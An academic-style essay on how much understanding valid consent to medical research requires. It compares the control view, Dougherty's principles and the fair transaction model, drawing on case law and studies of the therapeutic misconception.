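
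Another option is to require Miguel to understand whatever relevant facts he could find out. Millum and Bromwich reply with a case in which an acquaintance of the participant has just read an unpublished study that reports risk C. The acquaintance could tell him about it, but it seems implausible that his consent is invalid because nobody did. This reply is not decisive, because Millum and Bromwich themselves think that consent can be invalid even when the doctor is blameless, and their opponents could say that this is such a case.

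Their opponents could also say that a decision is well informed if the person knows the best evidence available, so an undiscovered risk does not make it less informed. This would explain, without mentioning what his doctor knows, why Miguel's consent is valid in Unknown Risk. But it would also make his consent invalid if he and Dr. Llewellyn had both missed an important published risk.

### Withholding a risk as a form of control

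Millum and Bromwich explain the difference between these cases by what Dr. Llewellyn does. People have a right to make certain decisions for themselves, and someone can take control of another person's decision by threatening or deceiving them. When Dr. Llewellyn hides a risk that she has reason to think would matter to Miguel, she controls what he gets to consider, which makes his consent involuntary and so invalid. She cannot control his decision by failing to mention a risk that she has never heard of, or a beard that she has no reason to think he would care about.

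Bromwich and Millum call this kind of control fraudulent disclosure. A researcher commits it if she asks someone for permission and voluntarily withholds or misrepresents a fact that she knows and has reason to believe would affect that person's decision. Legal fraud ordinarily requires an intention to defraud, but a researcher can commit fraudulent disclosure while meaning well.

Their main example is from 1963, when three researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients to learn how quickly a weakened body would reject foreign cells. The physician who obtained most of the consents described the injection as a skin test for immunity or resistance, and said that a lump would form and disappear within a few weeks. The researchers did not mention cancer because they thought the word would frighten patients needlessly,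 but that expectation also gave them reason to think that some patients would refuse if they heard it.

The patients knew they were agreeing to an injection of cells, so they arguably understood enough for valid consent on Millum and Bromwich's account. The control view explains why their consent was invalid anyway.

Suppose, however, that Dr. Llewellyn hides risk C but Miguel has already learned about it from someone else. His consent then seems valid, which might suggest that his understanding was what mattered. Millum and Bromwich answer that she tried to control his decision and failed. Her attempt was disrespectful and wrong, but only successful control makes consent invalid. This is a good answer because it explains why knowing about C protects Miguel here, although he could validly consent without that knowledge in Unknown Risk.

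The control view is less clear when someone other than the person asking for consent hides the risk. If the manufacturer conceals risk C from both Dr. Llewellyn and Miguel, she tells him everything she knows, but the manufacturer has still controlled what he could consider. Millum and Bromwich say that another person's illegitimate control can undermine a decision, which suggests that Miguel's consent is invalid. But their disclosure rule applies only to the person asking for consent.

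In Millum and Bromwich's 2021 version of that rule, the person receiving consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the person giving consent would reasonably expect to hear it. Expectations matter because silence can mislead. For example, up to a third of people who have a lumbar puncture get a headache from it. Patients expect doctors to mention such common problems, so if a doctor doesn't mention headaches, most will infer that there is no such risk.

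A researcher can also control a participant's decision while stating every relevant fact. She might explain a study in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish, or use so much jargon that a participant cannot tell whether the study is safe. Bromwich and Millum also describe a Dr. Singh, who learns at a conference that many participants mistake research procedures for care intended to benefit them, but goes on enrolling her patients as before. Bromwich and Millum think she has failed in her duty to disclose, because she now knows how her patients are likely to misunderstand her.

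Some relevant facts are private. A participant who has vowed not to support the projects of adulterers might ask whether a researcher has ever been unfaithful. Bromwich and Millum think the researcher may refuse to answer, but she must make it clear that she is withholding something so that he can decide whether to join without knowing. Signing a lucrative contract to keep a drug's risks secret would not entitle her to withhold them. She already has a duty to disclose those risks, so signing the contract would be wrong.

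### A fair opportunity to understand

A researcher must give people a fair opportunity to understand what she discloses, but she does not have to make sure that they understand all of it. Bromwich and Millum describe Dawn, who signs up for an asthma study that pays up to $260. The consent form is easy to read, but she gets bored within two minutes and goes back to watching television. She is ashamed of this and does not tell the researcher. Gabriel, who has taken part in half a dozen trials, tells his doctor that he stopped reading and trusts her judgment more than his own. The doctor is willing to explain the study, but he is not interested.

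Bromwich and Millum think that both may have given valid consent. Faden and Beauchamp hold that Dawn has not authorized the study unless she substantially understands it, however good her opportunity to understand it was.

It may still be wrong to enroll someone who has validly consented. In another of Millum and Bromwich's cases, Billy stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial for people with epilepsy. He asks no questions and barely skims the form. He knows that surgeons will open his skull and implant something in his brain, but he probably does not understand how serious the risks are. If the doctor explained the risks clearly enough, his consent may be valid. But Millum and Bromwich think that researchers also have some duty to help people make good decisions, and that this duty is much more stringent for brain surgery than for low-risk biobank research. They suggest testing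 the understanding of participants like Billy.

In practice, Millum and Bromwich might turn away some of the same people as Faden and Beauchamp would. Faden and Beauchamp would say that Billy has not authorized the surgery, while Millum and Bromwich would say that he may have, but that the researchers should not let him make such a bad decision.

### Replies to the control view

Dougherty has proposed a different explanation of why withholding a risk can make consent invalid. Dougherty argues that consent-receivers have a duty to put consent-givers in a good enough position to decide. If they break this duty and the other person agrees as a result, they cannot use the agreement to justify what they do. Dougherty later returned to the subject in *The Grounds of the Disclosure Requirement for Informed Consent* (2021), a reply to the 2021 article.

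This principle also covers some cases in which nobody hides anything. In one, a physician gives an anxious patient a sedative that makes him think less clearly and worry less about risks, and he agrees to an operation because of these effects. Dougherty thinks the consent is invalid because the physician has made the patient less able to decide.

The two explanations disagree about careless researchers. Suppose that medical journals have widely reported a serious risk of an experimental drug, but the researcher hasn't read the reports and so doesn't mention the risk. Bromwich and Millum say that she has failed in her professional duty to know about her field and has wronged the participant, but that his consent may still be valid, because her ignorance gives her no control over his decision. They would judge the case differently if she had deliberately avoided learning about the risk. In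 Dougherty's view, the duty to disclose extends to facts that the researcher can reasonably be expected to know, so if the participant agreed because she failed to tell him about the risk, his consent is invalid.

Dougherty's answer may seem more plausible from the participant's point of view, since he was equally unprepared for the risk whether the researcher hid it or had never read about it. But Millum and Bromwich can reply that only a researcher who hides the risk takes the decision away from him.

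Another reply to the 2021 article treats consent as a speech act, something we do by saying or signing something. The philosopher J. L. Austin observed that speech acts work only in the right circumstances. A bride who says "I do" at the rehearsal is not yet married, even if she understands the words. Similarly, a research participant could meet all of Millum and Bromwich's conditions and still fail to give valid consent if the proper procedures, such as review by an ethics board, were not in place. Participants can rely on this review without knowing how it works.

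This is a fair point about institutions, but it does not show that people must understand more. Millum and Bromwich claim only that their conditions cover what a person must understand to give valid consent, and they allow that valid consent has other requirements. Consent also probably does not always depend on formal procedures, since Yusef can let Shannon kiss him without any.

Millum and Bromwich apply the same conditions to medicine, contracts and sex, and challenge anyone who wants more understanding in medicine to explain why. MacDougall (2021), in *Must Consent Be Informed?*, uses Kant's political philosophy to explain why the law requires doctors to tell patients the likely consequences of treatment before obtaining their consent. On this view, people's rights to freedom give them a duty to form a state, and the state has the authority to settle what counts as consent in different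 kinds of transaction. MacDougall thinks this can justify at least a legal duty to disclose what a reasonable person would want to know. The law could then require more of doctors than of people who borrow cars, even if consent has the same moral basis in both cases.

### Battery and negligence

English courts separate ignorance of an act from ignorance of its risks much as Millum and Bromwich do. A doctor who touches a patient without consent commits battery, even if the touching does no harm. A patient who sues for negligence must show that the doctor failed to take reasonable care and caused harm as a result.

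In *Chatterton v Gerson* (1981), a woman with chronic pain around an operation scar agreed to let a specialist inject a nerve-blocking solution near her spinal cord. After a second injection, she lost feeling in her right leg. She argued that her consent was not real because the doctor had not explained this risk. The judge held that a patient's consent is real once she knows "in broad terms" the nature of the procedure, and that a complaint about undisclosed risks belongs in negligence. Her battery claim therefore failed, and so did her negligence claim. By contrast, the judge thought that a hospital had committed battery when it mistakenly circumcised a boy who had come in to have his tonsils out.

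In negligence cases, courts then had to decide which risks doctors must disclose. According to *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, a study of public attitudes to using AI to obtain consent to surgery, UK law relied until recently on doctors' professional judgment. The Supreme Court rejected this approach in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a Scottish appeal that English courts also follow. Nadine Montgomery was small and had diabetes, so there was a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, partly because she thought most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

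The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. A surgeon who knows that a patient is a concert pianist would therefore have to mention even a small risk of a numb fingertip.

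Montgomery won her case in negligence. Her obstetrician withheld a risk that the obstetrician knew about and expected to affect patients' decisions, which fits Bromwich and Millum's description of fraudulent disclosure. On the control view, withholding such a risk can invalidate a patient's consent, but English courts usually treat the consent as real and ask whether the patient would have avoided the harm if the doctor had told her. The judge in *Chatterton* said that withholding information in bad faith would invalidate consent, but Bromwich and Millum do not require bad faith.

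In the United States, courts often draw on the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law. Under section 892A, consent is effective only if the person giving it has the capacity to consent or the power to consent on someone else's behalf. The consent must also be to the particular conduct or to substantially the same conduct. If people limit their consent to a certain time or area, it is effective only within those limits. This is close to Millum and Bromwich's idea of waiving a right against a particular act.

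Under Section 892B, consent to someone's conduct is normally effective for all the consequences of that conduct. The exception applies when a person consents because of a substantial mistake about the nature of the invasion of their interests or the extent of the harm to expect, and the other party knows about the mistake or caused it by misrepresentation. The consent is then not effective for the unexpected invasion or harm.

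In Unknown Risk, Miguel's consent would be effective under this section, because Dr. Llewellyn does not know that he is mistaken about the harm to expect. In Undisclosed Known Risk, it would probably not be effective for the harm from risk C if he agreed because he thought there was no such risk and she knew he thought so. A mistake about harm can therefore make the consent itself ineffective. The judge in *Chatterton* accepted this only where the doctor acted in bad faith. Even so, most American courts treat a doctor's failure to disclose risks as negligence.

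Section 892B and the control view also give different answers in Misconceived Consent. Dr. Llewellyn explained the risks clearly and did not know Miguel had misunderstood her, so his consent to the first injection would be effective under section 892B and valid on the control view. But once he tells her he is sure the vaccine is safe, she knows of his mistake. If she explains the risks again and he still does not believe her, his consent to a second injection might not be effective under section 892B for the harm he does not expect. On the control view, she would only have to give him another fair opportunity to understand.

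## Consent as a fair transaction

Miguel, who was sure that an experimental vaccine was safe because a doctor had offered it to him, is not unusual among research participants. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of what clinical trial participants, or the parents of child participants, understood. About 76% understood that they could withdraw at any time, and 67% understood the risks and side effects. In studies that asked participants to name at least one risk, only 55% could. They had the most trouble with randomization, in which chance determines who gets which treatment, and only 52% understood it. Tam and colleagues found no improvement over 30 years.

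Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, were stricter about which studies to include, and excluded interviews and any study that had not published its questionnaire, which left 14 studies. Between 10% and 96% of participants understood randomization, depending on the study. The range was 7% to 100% for risks and 63% to 100% for the right to withdraw. Participants were also poor judges of how much they knew. In an Argentine study of rheumatology patients, 51% rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% scored that well when tested.

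People may understand how a trial works but not what it could do to them. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* (2025) reports a survey of 80 men invited to join a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer. More than 80% knew about randomization and that they could decline. Fewer than half correctly answered questions about the trial's risks or its unproven nature.

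These figures partly measure memory. Most of the questionnaires in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review asked people to recall what the consent form had said, in one case up to five years later. In an Italian study, patients could look up the answers in the form, and in one group every patient got the risks right. Someone who has forgotten the risks may well have understood them when signing. But the tests can also overstate understanding. Tam and colleagues found that participants did worse on several topics when they had to answer in their own words instead of picking from a list.

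### The therapeutic misconception

In 1982 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues reported on interviews with psychiatric patients who had joined clinical trials. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2023) reports that the patients could explain randomization and placebos in theory but did not apply this to themselves. When asked how the researchers would decide on the treatment, one patient said "I hope it isn't by chance" and added that each participant would probably get the medication they needed. Appelbaum and his colleagues called this the therapeutic misconception.

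Cancer patients still make the same mistake. In interviews for *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals* (2023), one patient said that a computer would assign treatments at random, but then explained that someone would enter the details of a patient's condition and the computer would identify the more appropriate treatment. This patient had learned the word "random" and would probably have passed a test that asked only for it.

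Researchers have defined the therapeutic misconception in several ways. In *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007) proposed a consensus definition: people have the misconception if they don't understand that the defining purpose of clinical research is to gain knowledge that applies beyond the patients enrolled, whether or not those patients may also benefit. Participants who hope that a trial will help them are therefore not necessarily confused. Those who only overestimate their chances of benefiting are making a separate mistake, which some writers call therapeutic misestimation.

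Even experts find it hard to say what participants ought to believe about a study's purpose. At the workshop where Henderson and colleagues began work on their definition, everyone agreed that a study's purpose is not only to help the patients enrolled in it, but they disagreed about whether helping them could be one of its purposes. In a survey of American oncologists, 20% thought the main purpose of research was to give participants state-of-the-art treatment.

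This makes it hard to say how common the misconception is. In Tam and colleagues' analysis, 62% of participants did not have it, so about 38% did. But Tam and colleagues counted people as having it if they did not realize that success was uncertain, which is closer to misestimation than to the consensus definition. *Rapid Ethical Appraisal* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 21 African studies in which the misconception was also common, and adds that people in poor areas often see research as development aid. A large minority of participants probably misunderstand what kind of activity they have joined, and in some trials a majority may.

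### From poor comprehension to a new account

Miller and Wertheimer used the therapeutic misconception, the failure to understand how research differs from treatment, to argue against the theory of consent as autonomous authorization. A colleague of Wertheimer's describes their argument in a tribute on the blog of PRIM&R, an American research ethics organization. According to the theory, people validly consent to research only if they substantially understand what they are authorizing. Many participants have the therapeutic misconception, which is a substantial failure of understanding. On this theory, their consent is therefore invalid, and it seems to follow that the research is unethical. Yet most people who accept the theory do not believe that so much clinical research is unethical. Miller and Wertheimer conclude that something is wrong with the theory.

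One could instead conclude, as Pietrzykowski and Smilowska do, that something is wrong with the research. They call present routines for respecting patients' autonomy in trials "ethically questionable, if not explicitly flawed". Researchers have a strong interest in believing that their work is ethical, and they have been wrong before. In 1963, doctors in Brooklyn injected patients with cancer cells and thought it kinder not to use the word "cancer". Miller and Wertheimer have shown that many people hold inconsistent beliefs, but we need a further reason to give up the belief about understanding rather than another.

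Defenders of the theory can also question how many participants fail its test. Beauchamp and Faden require people to understand only material facts, and the questionnaires also cover many other facts. A participant who does not know whether the investigators can see who is getting which drug may still understand everything that matters to the decision. Ignorance of the risks is harder to dismiss in this way.

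It is also unclear whether participants have had a fair chance to understand. Tam and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which better consent forms and longer discussions significantly improved understanding, though multimedia presentations did not. In a Canadian study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe, 10% of participants admitted they had been afraid to ask questions. A reader of the PRIM&R post complained of consent forms that run to 18, 24 or even 32 pages and are harder to read than *The Economist*. If such forms are typical, the comprehension data are also a problem for Miller and Wertheimer, because an account based on fairness does not excuse researchers who give people a document they have little hope of following.

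### Two trials for depression

In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, Miller and Wertheimer (2011) propose that consent to research is valid when researchers treat participants fairly as the participants make decisions that fit their own preferences and values. Understanding still matters, but how much is necessary depends on what is fair to both sides in the circumstances.

They think the autonomy theory is unfair to participants because it can keep them out of research that they would probably want to join and that would probably benefit them, or at least not harm them. They think it is also unfair to researchers. A researcher cannot directly know what a participant understands, so she needs fair notice of when she may treat the consent as valid and enroll the person. There must also be some limit to how much she has to do to make sure participants understand.

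Miller and Wertheimer's main evidence is a pair of imaginary trials. In the first, researchers compare two standard treatments for depression that they expect to have similar risks and benefits. The researchers explain clearly that treatments are assigned by chance, but some participants still believe that the doctor will pick the one that is best for them. Miller and Wertheimer think these participants have validly consented, because they chose freely after an adequate explanation and can expect to do about as well in the trial as outside it. They also think it would be disrespectful to turn these participants away because they misunderstood.

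In the second trial, researchers compare an experimental antidepressant with a placebo. Again some participants believe that the doctor will choose for them. This time the belief hides a possible harm, because they may get no active treatment for their depression. The risks and benefits of the new drug are also much less certain than those of a standard one. Miller and Wertheimer think the misconception makes these participants' consent invalid.

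The more a participant stands to lose compared with ordinary care, the more they must understand for their consent to be valid. Researchers comparing two similar treatments in conditions close to normal practice need only make a minimal effort to correct participants' misconceptions. If a trial could leave participants significantly worse off, researchers must do more to explain it and to test whether participants have understood.

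Miller and Wertheimer can say that the placebo participants' consent is itself defective. This is an advantage over Millum and Bromwich's account for anyone who thinks that those participants have not consented. The participants know that the researchers will give them either a new drug or a dummy pill, and nobody has hidden anything from them. On Millum and Bromwich's account, participants need only know which rights they are waiving, so their consent is valid, and the strongest objection left is that the researchers should not act on it.

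The autonomy theory, however, might handle the two trials just as well. If the two standard treatments are equally good for the participants, a reasonable patient may not care how researchers choose between them. Randomization would not be a material fact, and someone who missed it could still substantially understand the trial. In the placebo trial, randomization is plainly material. Faden and Beauchamp could therefore accept both of Miller and Wertheimer's verdicts without giving up the requirement of understanding. The accounts would differ only where a participant has missed something material but the trial still offers them a favorable balance of expected benefits and risks.

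Participants' preferences raise a further difficulty. Suppose two people in the first trial both believe that the doctor will choose for them. One would not mind learning the truth. The other has had bad experiences with antidepressants, wants a doctor who knows her history to choose, and would refuse to let the choice be made at random. Both face the same risks and received the same explanation. Miller and Wertheimer say that taking part should fit a person's preferences and values, which suggests that the second person's consent is invalid. But they also want researchers to have fair notice, and her researcher cannot know about this preference unless someone asks. The account provides no way to weigh fairness to the researcher, which favors treating her consent as valid, against fairness to her.

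It is also hard to say how much someone stands to lose without knowing what they care about. Heynemann and colleagues discuss early cancer trials supported by the US National Cancer Institute. Scans showed a response to treatment in about 4% of patients between 1974 and 1982, and in about 12% between 2000 and 2019. The drugs' side effects killed fewer than 1% in the periods for which they give figures. Patients in these trials therefore seem to have less and less to lose, and on Miller and Wertheimer's account the understanding required might fall too. But these patients have usually run out of standard treatments, and some would rather spend their remaining time at home than in hospital having extra scans. A review board can estimate the chance of a response, but each patient has to judge whether that chance is worth a month of their life, and needs to understand the trial to do so.

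### Taking part in research without knowing it

The PRIM&R tribute praises Miller and Wertheimer's article but expresses doubt that the level of risk should determine how much we care whether people understand that they are in research. A doctor tailors care to the individual patient, whereas a researcher follows a protocol designed to produce knowledge for others. Respect for participants seems to require us to care whether they know this, however safe the study is.

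Henderson and colleagues describe the possible wrong as a dignitary injury. Participants who lacked information essential to their decision may be wronged even if they suffer no physical harm, and even if they benefit. This objection is serious because many of the rights that consent protects can be violated without causing harm, as in the law of battery.

Miller and Wertheimer can reply that their participants did consent, and that researchers told them they were joining a study. Besides, the duty to tell people may not depend on consent. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* (2025) cites surveys in which many people wanted to know whether they were in research even when a review board had waived the consent requirement. We could owe people this information out of respect for their wishes. If so, a researcher who never mentioned the study would have wronged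 them, but a participant who was told about it and did not take it in would have no such complaint.

The opinions of patients and review boards partly fit Miller and Wertheimer's approach. *Empirical research related to the ethics of pragmatic clinical trials* (2025) reviews studies of opinion about trials within routine care. Both groups tend to accept a simpler consent process when the risks are low and people can easily opt out. They are more worried about merely notifying patients, especially when a trial affects an individual's treatment. But these opinions concern the process, and someone can accept a short conversation in place of a long form while still expecting participants to understand the conversation.

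It is also unclear whether fairness makes consent valid or makes it permissible to proceed without valid consent. In the 2011 article, Miller and Wertheimer say it makes consent valid, but Bolinger's summary of their wider account suggests that fairness can sometimes replace consent. *Fair Consent Transactions and Ethical Pluralism* suggests that ethical pluralism, the view that several independent moral considerations can bear on an act, may better explain why fairness matters. A pluralist could say that participants in the first depression trial have not validly consented, but that including them is still permissible because the risks are low and excluding them would not benefit them.

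The two descriptions differ in what the researcher should do once she learns of the mistake. If a participant in the first trial validly consented, she may have little to put right. If the consent was invalid and she merely had good enough reasons to proceed, she should probably tell the participant, ask again, and offer to remove their data. The second response seems better, since it takes little effort and gives the participant the decision they thought they were making.

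### Trials that are already in the participant's interests

Gopal Sreenivasan argued in *The Lancet* in 2003 that people can validly consent to research without understanding everything investigators must tell them. In a later version, *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007), he says that the standard view confuses an ethical aspiration with a minimum standard. Researchers should hope that people will understand what they hear, but this does not mean that consent is invalid when they don't. He also objects that the standard view makes investigators wholly responsible for whether participants understand.

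Sreenivasan argues that so many participants misunderstand trials that strictly requiring comprehension would put valuable research at risk, so we should want a very good justification for the requirement. The obvious justification is that people need to understand the risks and benefits to protect their own interests, but in some trials others have already protected those interests. These trials are past the first phase of testing, comply with the regulations, and have satisfied an independent ethics committee. They are also worth joining for the participant's own sake, regardless of what future patients might gain. If a competent adult hears the relevant information and freely agrees to such a trial, Sreenivasan thinks the consent is "perfectly valid" even if they have misjudged the trial's risks and benefits.

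Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, replies that no trial fits the argument. Even a trial that compares two accepted treatments, where doctors sincerely disagree about which is better, is usually a slightly worse deal than ordinary care, because the researchers almost always need extra blood draws, scans, biopsies or lumbar punctures to collect their data. These procedures carry risks without helping the participant. A few studies need no extra procedures, because researchers can learn what they want from the results of normal treatment. Participants in those studies are right to think that their care is directed at their own good, so they do not have the therapeutic misconception.

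Bromwich also thinks that Sreenivasan cannot simply extend the argument to all low-risk research. The argument was that a participant's ignorance does not matter because the trial is already in their interests. That justification fails if the trial is even slightly worse for them than ordinary care.

Her reply is a strong objection to the claim that Sreenivasan's argument rescues most research, but she probably goes too far in saying that it rescues none. A trial can include a blood draw and still be worth joining, for instance if it gives people access to treatment that they could not otherwise get. Henderson and colleagues define the therapeutic misconception as not understanding that the study exists to produce knowledge, so participants can have it even in a trial that is good for them. For example, someone may benefit from a pill and believe that a doctor chose it, although a computer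 chose it at random.

The deeper problem with Sreenivasan's argument is that a transaction can be good for someone who has not authorized it. An ethics committee can establish that a trial is in a person's interests, but it cannot consent on that person's behalf. Sreenivasan does not claim otherwise, since he still requires the participant to agree. The committee's judgment removes one reason for requiring participants to understand the risks, but it does not rule out others, and anyone who values understanding for the sake of self-government will think there are others.

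Sreenivasan suggests, more boldly, that since we accept an ignorant refusal to take part in such trials, perhaps we should also accept an ignorant agreement. Bromwich answers that leaving someone alone after an ignorant refusal violates none of their rights, but a doctor who acts on invalid consent intrudes on their body without permission. This explains why consent needs some understanding when refusal may need almost none, but not how much it needs. Bromwich leaves open whether participants must understand the risks or only the act itself.

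She does warn against watering consent down for convenience. If we accept a lower grade of consent for low-risk research and require real consent only when the risks are high, what we call consent may no longer serve the purpose of consent. Miller and Wertheimer would answer that what they accept in the first depression trial is real consent. To support that answer, they need to say what a participant must understand even when the risk is close to zero. A person who did not realize they would be given a drug would not have consented to taking it, no matter how fair the conversation or how safe the drug.

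### Ordinary care and research

The bioethicist Lynn Jansen has argued for different models of consent in medical care and in research. In her case Routine Procedure, a patient called Ellen has had a fair opportunity to be informed but is not informed. Jansen thinks that Ellen's consent still makes the procedure permissible, though she concedes that the consent may be better described as "morally transformative" than as informed.

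There is a good reason to demand more of consent in research. If Ellen does not listen, she can still normally rely on her doctor to choose with her health in mind. A research participant who does not listen may rely on the researcher in the same way, but the researcher has a protocol to follow and may order a biopsy that does not benefit the participant. The therapeutic misconception leads participants to trust that the researcher is looking after their interests even when the researcher is acting for another purpose.

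If that is the reason for having two models, however, the boundary between care and research is only a rough guide to which one applies. Doctors in ordinary practice also have other aims, such as training medical students, who have practiced pelvic examinations on women. And research is becoming harder to tell apart from care. Heynemann and colleagues quote an American network of cancer centers, which states in its guidelines that the best management of any cancer patient is in a clinical trial. If a patient reads that and concludes that the trial is treatment, their own doctors have misled them.

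Separating care from research also gives different results from Miller and Wertheimer's sliding scale. Suppose that research always requires participants to understand that it is research. Then the people in the first depression trial who expect the doctor to choose for them may not have validly consented, although they risk almost nothing. But a patient who, like Ellen, ignores a clear explanation of dangerous but ordinary surgery may have validly consented. These results are backwards if the size of the possible loss is what matters. They make sense only if understanding is required mainly so that people know when the person asking for their consent has aims other than their good.

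## Consent by someone who knows that they do not understand

Miguel was sure that the experimental vaccine was safe, so he did not realize that he had misunderstood anything. Other people know that they do not understand what they are agreeing to. They may have stopped reading the form, read it carefully and got lost, or asked about a risk that nobody can yet describe. Someone who knows that they do not understand a matter and decides anyway is in a state of known ignorance.

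Dougherty thinks that someone who knows that they do not understand can sometimes give valid consent. When they can depends on why ignorance makes consent invalid in other cases. Dougherty gives two separate reasons, one about what the consent-receiver failed to do and the other about how badly placed the consent-giver was to decide.

### What the consent-receiver owes

Dougherty takes an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in which officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and the waste injures a pedestrian who takes a shortcut through the site. Whether the officials are responsible for the injury depends partly on the pedestrian's choice to walk there, but also on whether the officials had a good reason to dig, tried to limit the danger, and warned people about it.

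Dougherty turns this thought into the Facilitative Duty Principle, under which consent-receivers cannot rely on an agreement that results from their failure to help the other person decide. The principle covers threats as well as silence. If an officer tells an innocent protester to join a research study or go to prison, the officer cannot rely on the consent that follows.

Two cases about radium show how far the duty to inform extends. In 1900, before anyone has discovered that radioactivity is dangerous, a researcher gives a patient a radium enema after disclosing every risk the researcher knows of. In 2000, another researcher knows about the danger but gives the same enema without mentioning it. The two patients are equally ignorant of the danger, but only the patient in 2000 can complain that the researcher broke a duty to inform them. The researcher in 1900 could not have had a duty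 to disclose a danger that nobody had discovered.

Millum and Bromwich would also distinguish the two researchers, but they would say that the researcher in 2000 took control of the patient's decision. Dougherty replies that a researcher can fail a participant without controlling anyone. For example, a researcher might not bother to hand out information sheets because participants never seem to read them. Dougherty compares this researcher to a lazy professor whose sloppy course description leads students to take the wrong course. The students can reasonably complain, though the professor has neither controlled nor defrauded them.

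Breaking a duty to disclose information does not always make consent invalid. Dougherty imagines a political candidate who illegally hides a donation from the Illuminati Foundation. A neighbor invites the candidate to dinner, but would not have if the candidate had declared the money. The candidate has done wrong but is not trespassing in the neighbor's house, because the duty to declare donations exists for the sake of the public, not to help people choose their dinner guests.

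By contrast, researchers may have a duty to tell participants that a tobacco company is funding the study, because some of them would not want to take part in such a study. Dougherty finds it plausible that hiding this would make those participants' consent invalid. Other items on a consent form may serve only to keep researchers accountable to the public, and participants can validly consent without understanding them.

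In a comment on a University at Buffalo web page, Stephen Kershnar objects to Dougherty's article, arguing that valid consent depends only on the consent-giver's psychology and how it relates to what happens to them. If a patient has already learned about radium from a newspaper, it should not matter that the researcher kept quiet. Dougherty can accept this, because the researcher's silence would not then explain why the patient agreed. They disagree about the two radium patients, who have the same thoughts and undergo the same procedure in different years. Kershnar seems committed to saying that their consent is valid in both years or in neither.

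### How well placed the consent-giver must be

The Facilitative Duty Principle cannot explain every case of invalid consent. If a physician watches a patient sign a form while someone else holds a gun to the patient's head, the physician may have done everything possible to help, but still cannot operate based on that signature. A child's consent to surgery can also be invalid, however well the surgeon explains the operation.

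Dougherty therefore adds the Absolute Position Principle. If a consent-receiver knows that someone agreed because the person was not in a good enough position to decide, the consent-receiver cannot rely on the agreement, even if nobody could have improved the person's position. What counts as good enough depends on the decision, so people may need to be more sober to choose a tattoo than a roller coaster ride.

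The argument for this principle starts from the purpose of consent. Our rights protect us from other people, and consent lets us relax that protection to do worthwhile things with them. If almost any "yes" counted as valid consent, our rights would protect us too little, but if valid consent required too much, we would miss out on treatments, friendships and research that we have reason to want.

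Dougherty uses the refugee trapped in the shelter to show that ignorance alone can put someone in too poor a position to give valid consent. The medic could not explain the risks by gestures, and so broke no duty by leaving them unexplained. If the refugee's thumbs-up is still invalid, the reason must be the refugee's ignorance. In that case, the medic should be guided by the refugee's interests, including their values, as if the refugee were unconscious.

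Someone who thinks the thumbs-up is valid could also tell the medic to consider the refugee's interests, since it can be wrong to act on valid consent. To separate the two views, suppose that moving the refugee is slightly worse for the refugee than waiting but much safer for the medic. People can consent to things that are not in their own interest, so if the thumbs-up were valid, it would presumably permit the medic to move the refugee for the medic's own safety. That seems wrong when the refugee has no idea what they would be giving up, which supports Dougherty's verdict.

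Kershnar asks what makes a position "sufficiently favorable". Requiring a reasonable amount of information does not answer this, because we would then have to ask what makes that amount reasonable. If the answer depends on good consequences, then whether someone has given permission depends partly on what would follow from treating their words as permission. Dougherty could accept this for the general standard, much as a legislature sets an age of consent by considering its effects and courts then apply it without reconsidering them. But the standard remains vague. Dougherty suggests imagining cases where nobody can explain anything further, and asking what the person would still have to know. This gives a short list of major risks, major benefits and alternatives, and leaves out things like minor side effects.

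The radium patient of 1900 is a harder case, because radiation poisoning is surely a major risk and the patient did not understand it. If valid consent always requires people to understand the major risks, this patient's consent was invalid. Another commenter on the Buffalo page finds that hard to believe when the doctor is innocently ignorant too. The Absolute Position Principle, as Dougherty words it, does not invalidate this consent, because it applies only when the consent-receiver knows that the consent-giver is badly placed. But Dougherty draws a broader conclusion from it, that nobody validly consents without understanding certain things about the risks. The principle supports that conclusion only if the consent-receiver's knowledge is irrelevant, in which case the patient of 1900 did not validly consent.

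### Why an ignorant refusal can bind

The refugee's thumbs-down could still count, even though the thumbs-up does not. Dougherty gives the similar example of a patient who is too drunk to consent to anti-nausea medicine. If the patient asks for it, the staff may be allowed to give it because it will help, but it does not follow that they may force the patient to take it if the patient refuses. It takes more drunkenness to invalidate a refusal than to invalidate consent.

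Bromwich's earlier point about trials helps explain this. A patient who consents gives up a right, whereas one who refuses keeps all of theirs. It makes sense to require people to know something about what they are giving up, but they need not know anything to keep their rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise notes that patients who know too little to authorize a treatment can often still refuse it.

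Consent depends on whether the person gives up a right, not on which word they use. Someone who tells a masseur "No, don't stop" is giving permission, but someone who answers "Yes" when a stranger asks "Shall I leave you alone?" is not.

Other considerations can still outweigh an ignorant refusal. Dougherty discusses John Stuart Mill's example of a person who is about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it will collapse. If there is no time to explain, you may hold them back without their consent. If they shouted "Let go!", most of us would probably hold on for the few seconds it takes to explain. But it would be much harder to justify strapping down a mistaken patient and operating on them. The patient's ignorance is just as serious as the walker's, but the surgeon would be doing far more to them against their will.

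Refusing can also be risky for people who know they do not understand. If the refugee refuses because they are in doubt, they still face a 10% chance of dying under the rubble.

### Agreeing to a surprise

Someone who agrees to a surprise knows that they don't know what the act itself will be. In Dougherty's example, Taylor asks to surprise Cameron by doing something to them unannounced, and Cameron agrees. Cameron seems to have consented to whatever the surprise turns out to be, despite having almost no idea what it is.

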